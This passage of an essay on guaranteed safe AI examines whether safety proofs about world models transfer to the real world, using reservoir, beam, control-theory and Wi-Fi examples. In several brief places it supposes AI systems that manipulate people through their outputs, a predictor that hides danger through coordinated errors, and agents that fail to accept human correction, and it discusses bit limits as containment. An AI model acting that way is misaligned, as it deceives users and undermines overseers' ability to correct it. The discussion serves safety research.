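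For the reservoir, the verifier might track only the lowest and highest possible levels. Under the rule with three releases, it starts at 50 and gets 45 to 55 after one hour, 40 to 60 after two and 35 to 65 after three. The range now includes both thresholds, so the release could be anything from 0 to 20. The verifier has no record of which release goes with which level, so it has to combine every level with every release. It gets 20 to 80 after four hours, 5 to 95 after five and −10 to 110 after six, when it raises an alarm.

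The alarm is false. The reservoir could reach 110 only if its gates were shut at 95, and the rule opens them fully at that level. In 2000, Edmund Clarke and colleagues described a systematic way to deal with false alarms, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A program replays the run that raised the alarm in the more detailed model. If the run is impossible there, the program looks for the distinction that the coarse model lost, restores it and tries again. Here it would split the range at 40 and 60, which gives the three cases of the proof above.

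The replay uses another model, not the real river, so refinement can remove looseness introduced by the verifier but not by the modelers. If the alarm involved an inflow of 30, a hydrologist would have to judge whether the river can produce it. A behaviour missing from the model is worse because it raises no alarm to investigate.

### Unknown odds

Engineers often know the odds of some events but not others. Suppose heavy rain falls on one day in ten, and the reservoir overflows only if the operator of an upstream dam opens its gates on a day of heavy rain. Nobody knows how likely the operator is to open the gates. An ordinary probability model requires a probability for this, so the modelers might assume one half, independent of the rain, and get a 5 percent risk of overflow each day.

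Imprecise probability makes that number unnecessary. The model contains a set of probability distributions, one for each way the operator might behave, and the verifier reports the highest risk that any of them gives. The risk is highest, at 10 percent, when the operator opens the gates on exactly the wet days. This is plausible, since the upstream operator has to release water from the same rain. The 10 percent bound is twice the first estimate, which rested on a guess, but it holds however the operator behaves.

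Economists call unknown odds of this kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends models of this type. They can specify probabilities for one variable while leaving another's unspecified. ARIA's programme, which Ammann now directs, is funding work on a modelling language that can express both known and unknown odds.

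### People as a range of possible actions

Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterministic models of people, which list what each person might do. These models can work well when something physical limits what people can do. Suppose the river naturally delivers 10 to 15 units an hour, and a farmer upstream has a pump that can take up to 5. The reservoir then receives between 5 and 15, which is the range that the three-release rule can handle forever. The modelers need to know the pump's capacity, but they don't have to predict how the farmer will use it.

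Similarly, suppose an automated car is following another car, both at 30 metres per second. Both can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the automated car needs half a second to react. It covers 15 metres in that time and then can stop in the same distance as the car ahead, so a gap of 15 metres prevents a rear-end collision however the other driver brakes. The braking limit comes from the tyres and road. If the car ahead hits a bridge pier, it stops faster than any tyres could stop it, and the proof no longer applies.

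No one has measured such a limit for persuasion. Ammann wants the framework to cover AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. Under her post, one commenter asked how to build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another pieced together an answer from Ammann's own proposals. Ammann suggests making the AI prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If people are immune to manipulation by messages shorter than N bits, they could safely use the system up to N times.

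That commenter also noted that nobody knows a good value for N, that a thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than the same thousand over a year, and that the AI's response time could carry information too. A more fundamental problem is that a limit on bits restricts how many different messages an AI could send, but not what any one of them might do. If operators are waiting for a flood forecast, the AI can do a lot of harm just by declining to give one.

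### A false picture that supports a true guarantee

Structural engineers can also get a true guarantee from a model of the stresses that is usually false. If a designer can find any distribution of internal forces that balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the material's strength, the structure will not collapse under those loads, even if the real forces are quite different. Aleksei Gvozdev proved an early version of this theorem in the Soviet Union in the 1930s. The British engineer Jacques Heyman called it the "safe theorem" and applied it to stone arches and cathedrals.

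A steel beam is built into a wall at each end and carries an even load along its length. The load produces a bending moment, the turning effect that the steel has to resist at each point. The laws of balance require only that the moment at the ends and the moment in the middle add up to a fixed total, say 120 units. The split depends on how stiff the walls are and whether they have settled, which the designer does not know. Standard elastic theory with perfectly rigid walls gives 80 at the ends and 40 in the middle.

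Suppose the steel can resist 70 units at any point. By the elastic figures, the ends are overloaded. The designer instead assumes 60 at the ends and 60 in the middle, only because both are below 70, and the theorem allows this. In the real beam, if the walls are rigid, the ends reach 70 and yield. They bend a little without losing strength, and the middle takes the remaining 50. The beam stands, even though its moments differ from those the designer assumed.

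The proof compares the energy needed to fold the beam with the energy the load can supply. To collapse, the beam must fold at both ends and in the middle. If each half tilts by a small angle θ, the ends bend by θ each and the middle by 2θ, so the steel absorbs 70 × 4θ = 280θ. Because the designer's figures balance the load, the load can supply only 60 × 4θ = 240θ, which is not enough to fold the beam.

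All of this depends on ductility, the ability of steel to bend at its full strength without breaking. A brittle beam with the same strength would crack when its ends reached 70. The ends would then carry nothing, and the middle would have to carry all 120 units. The theorem also requires that no part buckles first, that the beam sags too little to change the balance of forces, and that the load is no greater than assumed. Repeated loading needs a separate check, because small permanent bends can add up.

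Heyman's version for masonry assumes that stone joints cannot resist being pulled apart, that stone never crushes, and that blocks never slide. The first assumption is cautious, since mortar does hold a little. The other two can make a building seem safer than it is. Heyman argued that stresses in most old buildings are far too low to crush stone, but an engineer still has to check this for each building.

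The assumed 60 and 60 are not an over-approximation, because they don't include the real 70 and 50. The guarantee holds because the theorem proves that the unknown split doesn't affect whether the beam collapses, which is Strevens's condition for a harmless idealization. Such theorems require a system that tolerates the designer's error. An electricity grid can behave more like the brittle beam, because when one line fails, its load moves to others, which may then fail.

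### The dispute over world models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept the transfer proof but doubt that anyone can meet its conditions outside simple systems. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, objects that proofs about the physical world would need "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data" and a complete set of rules, which the sciences do not have. He points to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified the landing computer's software but proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

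Ammann replies that a model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can still be true. She argues that predicting how often a person infected with a virus will cough would take an impossible amount of data and computation, but to guarantee that the virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells would let it in. Because this test over-approximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

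Ammann is right about exactness. The three-release rule keeps the reservoir safe from any starting level between 0 and 100, so its proof needs no data about the initial level. Dalrymple asked for such a guarantee in the programme's original thesis, one that covers an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. Dickson's demand for complete data applies to models that predict a single future.

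Ammann's reply is weaker on whether a model's rules are complete. A sound model can be vague about everything it includes, but it has to include every route to the specified harm. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a check that paired proteins only with proteins would miss this route of infection. Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. She acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound, so the example is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

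In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes the objection that bears most directly on soundness. He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. But he thinks that proving a system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem and has only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

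Replacing "Is this plan safe?" with "Does the inflow stay between 5 and 15?" moves the problem, but it can also make it easier. A hydrologist with fifty years of records can say something useful about the second question, and the answer also applies to every later plan. Nothing is gained if the new question is as hard as the old one. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal that machines for making DNA should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

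Steve Omohundro, one of the people behind that proposal, replied under Ammann's post that he had meant something narrower. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible because the machine's designers can know how it works. However, the proof would not support the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

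In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach can work, but about powerful general AI when arguing that the world needs it. Ammann concedes much of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the behaviour of many people averages out. She also relies on runtime monitors to detect when a model is wrong, and she and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about what that implies for the guarantee.

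### What would decide it

To settle the dispute, the advocates would have to produce a model of some open system, one whose rules nobody wrote, that meets two conditions at once. The real system would never do anything the model excludes, even over a long period with capable people looking for exceptions. A plan proved safe in the model would also do its job about as well as the methods now in use. A model can easily meet the first condition alone by allowing everything, or the second alone by allowing very little. Better theorem provers cannot settle the dispute, because no theorem can establish that a real river stays between 5 and 15.

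ARIA's programme originally aimed for something close to this. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, with AI control that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The second thesis, from May 2026, starts with cybersecurity and sets the programme to finish at the end of 2027. Success with software would be valuable but would be weaker evidence in this dispute, because people wrote the rules that software follows. It would be better evidence if a grid stayed inside its model's bounds for several years under a verified controller that did not waste much capacity on caution. That would still not show whether anyone can do the same for people whom an AI is trying to persuade.

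A smaller test is the mechanical lock proposed in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), which would come with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of Dalrymple's co-authors. He wins if nobody has verified such a design and built at least three of the locks by the end of 2026, and he loses if experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and failed. A lock's designers control every part of it, but their model also has to allow for every tool a picker might bring.

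## Putting a number on the gap between model and world

A sound over-approximation has to include everything the river can do, and often nobody can guarantee that. The alternative is to accept that the model is wrong and limit its error. The simplest such limit is ε, the chance of error per step in the rule from Dalrymple and colleagues. Under that rule, a plan proved safe in the model is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

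If the reservoir model is wrong in one hour out of a thousand, the rule gives 97.6 percent for a day and about 0.016 percent for a year. To get 99.9 percent for a year, ε has to be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one wrong hour in a thousand years.

The ε in this rule is the chance that the model is wrong now, given that it has been right so far, which can differ greatly from the average error rate. If the wrong hours come in storms of ten hours each, an average of one wrong hour in a thousand means one storm per 10,000 hours, and the chance of a year without a storm is about 42 percent. Someone who knows that each hour has at most a 0.001 chance of error, but not how errors cluster, has to use the bound 1 − nε, which reaches zero after 1,000 hours.

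The rule also treats every hour in which the model is wrong as a disaster. For example, the three-release plan opens the gates fully when the level is above 60 and shuts them when it is below 40, and the river normally delivers 5 to 15 units an hour. A single hour with an inflow of 50 can't make the reservoir overflow, and if the inflow then returns to normal, the level is back in its usual range within seven hours. Measuring the size of the model's errors would be better than counting them.

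### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, researchers often plan in a model estimated from data, so they need to know how much the model's errors can worsen the resulting plan. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002.

A convenient version measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that in every state, under the plan's action, the model's distribution for the next state is within ε of the real one. Then for any event over H steps, such as "the reservoir overflows at some point",

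|P(event in the world) − P(event in the model)| ≤ Hε.

To see why, imagine a series of runs in which run k follows the world for its first k steps and the model for the rest, so run 0 is all model and run H is all world. Runs k − 1 and k differ only at step k, where run k − 1 follows the model and run k follows the world. Both follow the model afterwards, so a given outcome of step k has the same chance of leading to the event in either run. The probabilities of those outcomes differ by at most ε, so the probability of the event also differs by at most ε. Going from run 0 to run H takes H such changes, so the total difference is at most Hε.

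If a verifier calculates a 1 percent risk of overflow over a day and ε is 0.001, the real risk is at most 3.4 percent. Over a year, the bound Hε is 8.76, which is useless because no probability can be off by more than 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the linear bound is loose because it keeps adding ε at every step, even when no probability is left to misplace. They track the overlap between the two distributions and show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step. The error after H steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is the rule of Dalrymple and colleagues. In their worst case, a state lasts forever in one model and ends with probability ε at each step in the other. A dam that never breaks in the model but has an ε chance of breaking every hour in reality is such a case, so nobody who knows only ε can improve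 on the rule.

For a reservoir with 101 levels, a 24-hour horizon and a tolerance of 1 percent, the original proof, by Kearns and Singh, requires every transition probability to be accurate to about 2 parts in 100 billion, ignoring a constant factor. The argument from mixed runs requires accuracy to only about 8 parts in a million.

The lemma has a worse problem when the model is idealized. The exact-inflow model puts all its probability on one level, say 50. If the river delivers 9.7 units, the real level is 49.7, to which the model gave no probability. The total variation distance is then 1, the maximum, so the bound is useless after one hour even though the model was off by only 0.3 units. Total variation ignores how close two different states are, so it is the wrong measure for a simple deterministic model of a river.

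### Errors that fade and errors that grow

For a deterministic model we can measure the error in units of water. Let d be the most the model can be off after one step from the correct state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply a gap between two states. If the gap is e now, it is at most Le + d after the next step. Starting from no gap, the error after n steps is at most

d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) = d(L^n − 1)/(L − 1),

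or simply nd when L is 1. With d at 0.1, small changes in L make an enormous difference.

| L | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 116 | 13,780 |

The reservoir with a constant outflow has L = 1, because a gap between two levels just persists. A d of 2 over 24 hours gives the drift of 48 units from earlier. Now let the gates respond to the level:

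outflow = 10 + 0.1 × (level − 50).

A reservoir that is one unit too full now releases an extra 0.1 units an hour, so L falls to 0.9. With the same d of 2, the error cannot exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 units, and the level stays between 30 and 70 as long as the river stays within 2 units of its usual flow. The new plan extends the guarantee from about a day to indefinitely, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

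When L is above 1, better models help surprisingly little. At L = 1.1, a model ten times as accurate stays within the same error for only about 24 more steps. Errors grow this way when water has begun to cut through an earth dam, because a wider gap lets through more water, which widens the gap further. Dalrymple's requirement that an application be "predictable in principle" in effect constrains L.

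The formula can also be far too pessimistic. The three-release plan lets out 10 units at a level of 60 and 20 units at 60.01, so two almost equal levels can be 10 units apart an hour later. No finite L covers that jump, so the formula gives no bound. The proof by three cases still shows that the level stays between 35 and 65 forever, because keeping the water within limits doesn't require predicting its exact level.

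### Approximate bisimulation

The simulation relation behind sound over-approximation matches each real state with a model state that represents it exactly. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) allows the two to differ by up to δ. A relation between real states and model states is an approximate bisimulation with precision δ if every related pair meets three conditions.

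1. The measurements an observer would take in the two states differ by at most δ.
2. Whatever the real system can do next under some action, the model can match under the same action, and the two end up in a related pair again.
3. The same holds with the real system and the model exchanged.

The first two are enough for safety. If every state the model can reach is more than δ from every unsafe state, the real system is safe.

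Unlike Hε, δ doesn't grow with the horizon. With the gates that respond to the level, we can count a real level and a model level as related if they are within 20 units of each other. An hour later the gap is at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20, so they are still related, and δ is 20. Under the constant outflow, the gap can widen by 2 units every hour, so no fixed δ bounds it over every horizon.

*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) turns this into a method for finding plans. Suppose the gates keep their automatic response and a planner chooses only the extra outflow. The planner shrinks the safe range by δ at each end, leaving 20 to 80, and finds a plan that keeps the model inside it. The real gates may then take any action that the plan permits in a related model state. Girard proves that this is safe, and that the resulting controller permits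 at least everything that would be allowed if the real safe range had shrunk by 2δ at each end, leaving 40 to 60.

Girard also points out a problem with an older way of transferring plans, which runs the model alongside the real system. If the model is deterministic, the controller picks each action from the model's state and ignores the real system's state. Even if the plan has a valid proof, the controller won't respond to events the modelers left out.

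*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that these models exist, at whatever precision the designer chooses, for any system whose runs converge over time when they receive the same inputs. This convergence condition corresponds to L below 1. In practice, though, the "real system" in this research is a known set of equations, so δ is the distance between a simple model and a detailed one.

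### Optimal controllers with no margin

By the 1970s, control engineers could use linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control to design controllers for noisy systems described by linear equations. LQG control combines a filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, with a rule that chooses control inputs based on that estimate. In the model, this combination minimizes the expected value of a quadratic objective.

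Engineers also wanted to know how wrong the model could be before the real system became unstable. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans had shown that controllers that can measure the whole state directly always have a margin of about a factor of two in the strength of their actions. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that the full LQG controller has no guaranteed margin.

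Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one input. The model assumes that the controller's commands have strength 1, but their real strength is m. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, that is, m < 1 + 1/(df),

where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q). (This d is unrelated to the one-step error above.) The number σ is the strength of the random disturbances, and q is how heavily the designer penalizes deviations compared with control effort. With both at 1, the system becomes unstable if commands are about 5.6 percent stronger than the model assumes. With both at 10,000, an excess of 0.01 percent is enough. Whatever margin anyone hopes for, some choice of q and σ gives less. Doyle remarked that engineers often thought of raising these numbers as a way to make a design less sensitive to errors, so in this example the folk remedy made things worse.

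The LQG model had random disturbances in the system and random noise in the measurements, but it treated m as known. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a model can include its own uncertainty, but this protects a plan only against the kinds of error the modelers included.

Control theorists responded by putting the error into the design problem. In robust control, the designer starts with a nominal model and a set of permitted errors, such as every m from 0.8 to 1.25, and looks for one controller that works for all of them. A central tool is the small-gain theorem, which treats the model error as a separate component connected in a loop with the rest of the system. If the error can amplify a signal by a factor of at most a, the rest of the loop by at most b, and ab is less than 1, then a disturbance shrinks on each pass around the loop and eventually dies out. To tolerate an error of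 25 percent (a = 0.25), the designer has to keep b below 4.

It helps to know what kind of error to expect, because a controller designed only for errors in m can tolerate larger ones than a controller that must tolerate every error of a given size. Doyle suggested relaxing the filter's optimality by designing it for certain fictitious noises. This deliberately makes the model a worse description of the system, in the hope that the controller will tolerate larger errors.

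### Bayesian bounds on harm

Robust control treats all the errors in its set alike. A Bayesian system instead keeps many candidate theories of the world and uses data to judge how plausible each one is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether such a system could put an upper limit on the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is correct.

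They assume that one of the theories is correct, but not that we know which. Averaging the theories' forecasts of harm fails if the correct theory is in the minority. Taking the highest forecast always gives a valid upper limit, but a single implausible theory could then rule out every action. They compromise by taking the highest forecast among the theories that are still plausible.

Suppose that, given the data, the probability that the reservoir has no leak is 90 percent, that it has a slow leak 8 percent, and that it has a crack 2 percent. Under these three theories, the risk that it runs dry with tomorrow's plan is 1, 20 and 90 percent, respectively. The probability-weighted average risk is 4.3 percent. The bound is the highest risk under any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable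 theories. The bound is 20 percent when α is 0.05, which excludes the crack, and 90 percent when α is 0.01, which includes it.

The guarantee holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that the bound fails, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof relies on evidence seldom counting strongly against the true theory. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, if its prior is above α/δ, its probability stays above α, so it remains in the plausible set and the highest risk forecast in the set is at least as high as its own. For 95 percent confidence with α at 0.01, the true theory needs a prior above 20 percent, which is high when there are thousands of candidates.

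Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The machine had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so 95 percent confidence required an α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned very little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did roughly as well as plain averaging, and sometimes had both more explosions and lower earnings. Even a guardrail given the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10 percent risk on each action, because 25 such actions carry a 93 percent risk of an explosion.

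All of these bounds assume that the true theory is one of the candidates. The slot-machine experiment satisfied this assumption by construction, but deliberately idealized models violate it. If we know that every candidate is false, the true theory has a prior of zero, and α would have to be less than zero.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true distribution is not among the candidates and the data are independent draws from it, a Bayesian system's belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. These candidates predict the data best on average, but they may predict harm badly. Suppose a river's hourly inflow is usually close to 10, with a standard deviation of 1, but in one hour in a thousand a flood brings about 40. If all the candidates are bell curves, the best fit has a mean of about 10.03 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. It puts the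 chance of an inflow above 35 at less than one in 10^70. More data will only make the system more certain of this curve. Using the most alarming candidate that is still plausible doesn't help either, because all the plausible candidates are nearly the same curve.

The problem is worse when a system's own actions produce its data. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, borrow a result from economics about agents whose candidate models are all false. Such an agent settles on the models that best fit what it sees, but what it sees depends on what it does, so a false model and the behaviour based on it can reinforce each other indefinitely. For example, a controller that always keeps the reservoir near 50 will never find out that the dam leaks above 80. Xu and colleagues say that an AI system is guaranteed safe only if all the actions that can persist in this way are acceptable,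 and they consider this definition more concrete than that of Dalrymple and colleagues. It may be, but nobody can work out which actions can persist without knowing the true process, and nobody knows it.

A successor to the Bayesian bound, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leaves the gap to the world outside its theorems. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, and also serves as a guardrail that blocks outputs with too high a predicted risk of harm. They worry that training might produce a predictor that hides danger through many coordinated errors. They prove that

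P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They argue that both should be small, since training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. But they define danger by the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. They write that whether those probabilities reflect the real hazards is "not settled by our theorems". The theorem is about predictors that mislead people, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, such as mistakes about floods by a predictor that has never seen one.

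### Where ε could come from

Every bound so far takes some measure of the gap as an input, whether ε, d, δ, a set of permitted errors or a prior on the truth.

Researchers often just assume a value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) bounds how often an AI system that should accept human correction will fail to. For one kind of failure the bound is

P(failure) × Δ ≤ ε_ctrl + 4ε_model,

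where Δ is how much a failure costs under the true objective, ε_ctrl is how far the system's plan falls short of the best one, and ε_model limits the error in its learned objective across every possible history. The inequality is informative for someone who knows ε_model. But "every possible history" includes all those that nobody has ever observed.

Engineers can calculate part of the gap when they have a more detailed model. Girard and Pappas show that if a simple model is within δ₁ of a detailed one, and the detailed one is within δ₂ of a third system, the simple model is within δ₁ + δ₂ of the third. Engineers can calculate δ₁, but if the third system is the actual river, mathematics alone can't give them δ₂. It may be tiny for well-tested physics, but nobody has a figure for a model of human behaviour.

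Statistical theory has the same difficulty. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends its Bayesian bounds to models that can't represent the true dynamics, and measures the shortfall by the relative entropy between the true dynamics and the best available candidate, which can't be computed without knowing the true dynamics. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, so guaranteeing an ε of 0.001 this way requires a relative entropy of at most 0.000002 per step.

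The remaining option is to use test data and count how often the model misses, though no river has an hourly record long enough to confirm an ε of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The count also holds only for the states the tests visited, and a planner may reach others. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot never encountered the forklifts there during training. The paper calls existing estimates of this kind of error "conservative and often static" and proposes local estimates that the system updates as it operates, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

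Kearns and Singh called a state known once their program had tried every action there often enough to estimate the results well. In their planning model, every move out of the known states led to a single dead end that gave no reward. A safety proof could do the same but count the dead end as harm. The real risk over H steps would then be at most the probability, in the model, of causing harm or leaving the known states, plus Hε. The error bound ε would only have to hold in the known states.

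Limits on the size of an error are often easier to justify than limits on its frequency. A hydrologist can't show that the model is wrong less than once in a thousand years, but may be able to show that a farmer's pump can't take more than 5 units an hour. That limit is accurate enough if the gates respond to the level, because an L of 0.9 and a margin of 50 units tolerate an inflow error of up to 5, half the river's usual flow, for as long as the limit holds. Designers who can choose their plans and margins may do better to build systems that tolerate a crude figure than to look for a very precise one.

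## Guarantees defeated by what the model left out

Knowing how much water the farmer's pump can take doesn't help if the danger comes from something missing from the model. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the station's designers had not foreseen.

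*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof that the system's software was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Programmers write the program and its specification in terms of the same model, and the proof shows only that the two agree. If the model omits the moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and the alarm will still go off. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulation has the same limitation, because a simulator is also built on a model.

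The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can verify algorithms, because they are logical structures, but can't settle what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. *Editorial Process Verification*, one of several angry letters to the journal, objected that the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. However, Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* quotes Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, as writing that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

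Barwise blames much of the quarrel on the "Fallacy of Identification", mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. He sees no special problem for computers, because every theorem in applied mathematics applies to the world only as far as its model fits, and people understand the machines they build well enough to model them unusually faithfully. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. Fetzer himself came to see the question as how much confidence people need, and held that they cannot get it without testing the system (Fetzer 1990).

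Barwise seems right, but his reassurance applies to computers much more than to rivers and crowds, which nobody designed.

### Four kinds of omission

All the reservoir proofs so far assume that the outflow is whatever the planner orders. Suppose the outflow valve jams shut when the level is 50 and the river is delivering its usual 5 to 15 units an hour. The reservoir then overflows in the fourth hour at the earliest and the eleventh at the latest. The three-release plan orders the gates fully open once the level passes 60, but the valve stays shut. Planning for a wider range of inflows would not have prevented the overflow, nor would a better estimate of the model's error in the inflow, because the false assumption is about the outflow.

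A jammed valve is one route to harm that a model can omit. Modelers can also leave out a dependence between things they included, people's reactions, or an adversary.

| What the model lacks | In the reservoir | The assumption that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A route to harm | The outflow valve jams | Outflow equals what the planner orders |
| A dependence | The storm that fills the reservoir also cuts the power to its gates | High inflow and gate failure are unrelated |
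| A reaction by people | The farmer sees that the supply has become reliable and buys a second pump | The pumps upstream take at most 5 units an hour |
| An adversary | Someone makes the gauge show 30 whatever the level | Gauge readings are off by at most 2 units |

### Bugs around the edge of a proof

Many online services keep copies of their data on several servers, which have to agree even when machines crash and messages get lost. Programmers find such systems very hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three that came with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs.

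None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs. Eleven of the 16 were in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

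Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can drop or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a server more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server when it tried to catch up. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover the function's memory use.

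The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, which applications usually expect of such a system. IronFleet did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the gap and had not set out to prove this behaviour.

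The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about commercial software, but their location is more informative. The proofs held for the parts they covered, and the failures clustered in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary, few enough to test thoroughly. The team's own testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A world model has no such narrow boundary. The reservoir's equation, for example, meets the unmodeled world at the river, the gates, the gauge and the walls of the dam.

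Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In such accidents, the program does what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong behavior.

### Two sound proofs and a broken Wi-Fi standard

Wi-Fi networks have long protected their traffic with a standard called WPA2. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh secret key. They then encrypt each packet of data using the key and a counter. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof of the handshake's correctness. Other researchers proved the encryption secure, provided that the key is secret and no counter value is used twice with the same key.

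At Mathy Vanhoef's doctoral defence in July 2016, someone asked whether WPA2, which he recommended, was really secure. It seemed to be, because there had been no attacks in 14 years and researchers had proved it secure. Vanhoef and Frank Piessens later broke it with an attack they called KRACK, and Vanhoef (2017) recounts the exchange in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message. It sets its counter to zero and sends the fourth message as confirmation. An attacker within range blocks the confirmation, so the router treats its third message as lost and resends it. The laptop then installs the same key again, which resets the counter to zero, and the next packets reuse counter values.

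Reuse is disastrous because the encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the counter. Write ⊕ for the combining operation, under which anything combined with itself cancels out. If packets P₁ and P₂ use the same stream K, the attacker sees P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K. Combining these gives

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

so an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other without ever learning the key.

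Both proofs appear to be sound. The handshake does produce a secret key, and the encryption is secure if counter values never repeat. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied each part closely on its own, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. He thinks this is because analyzing them together is hard, since the number of cases grows very quickly as parts are added.

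Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix, the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the two researchers got around both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It included a power-saving sleep mode that looks irrelevant to security but gives attackers another way to exploit the protocol. With these interactions in the model, the paper proved that certain later fixes stop the known attacks and a much larger class of attacks. The better model solved the problem, but it came 15 years after the first proof, and only after an attack had shown what it needed to include.

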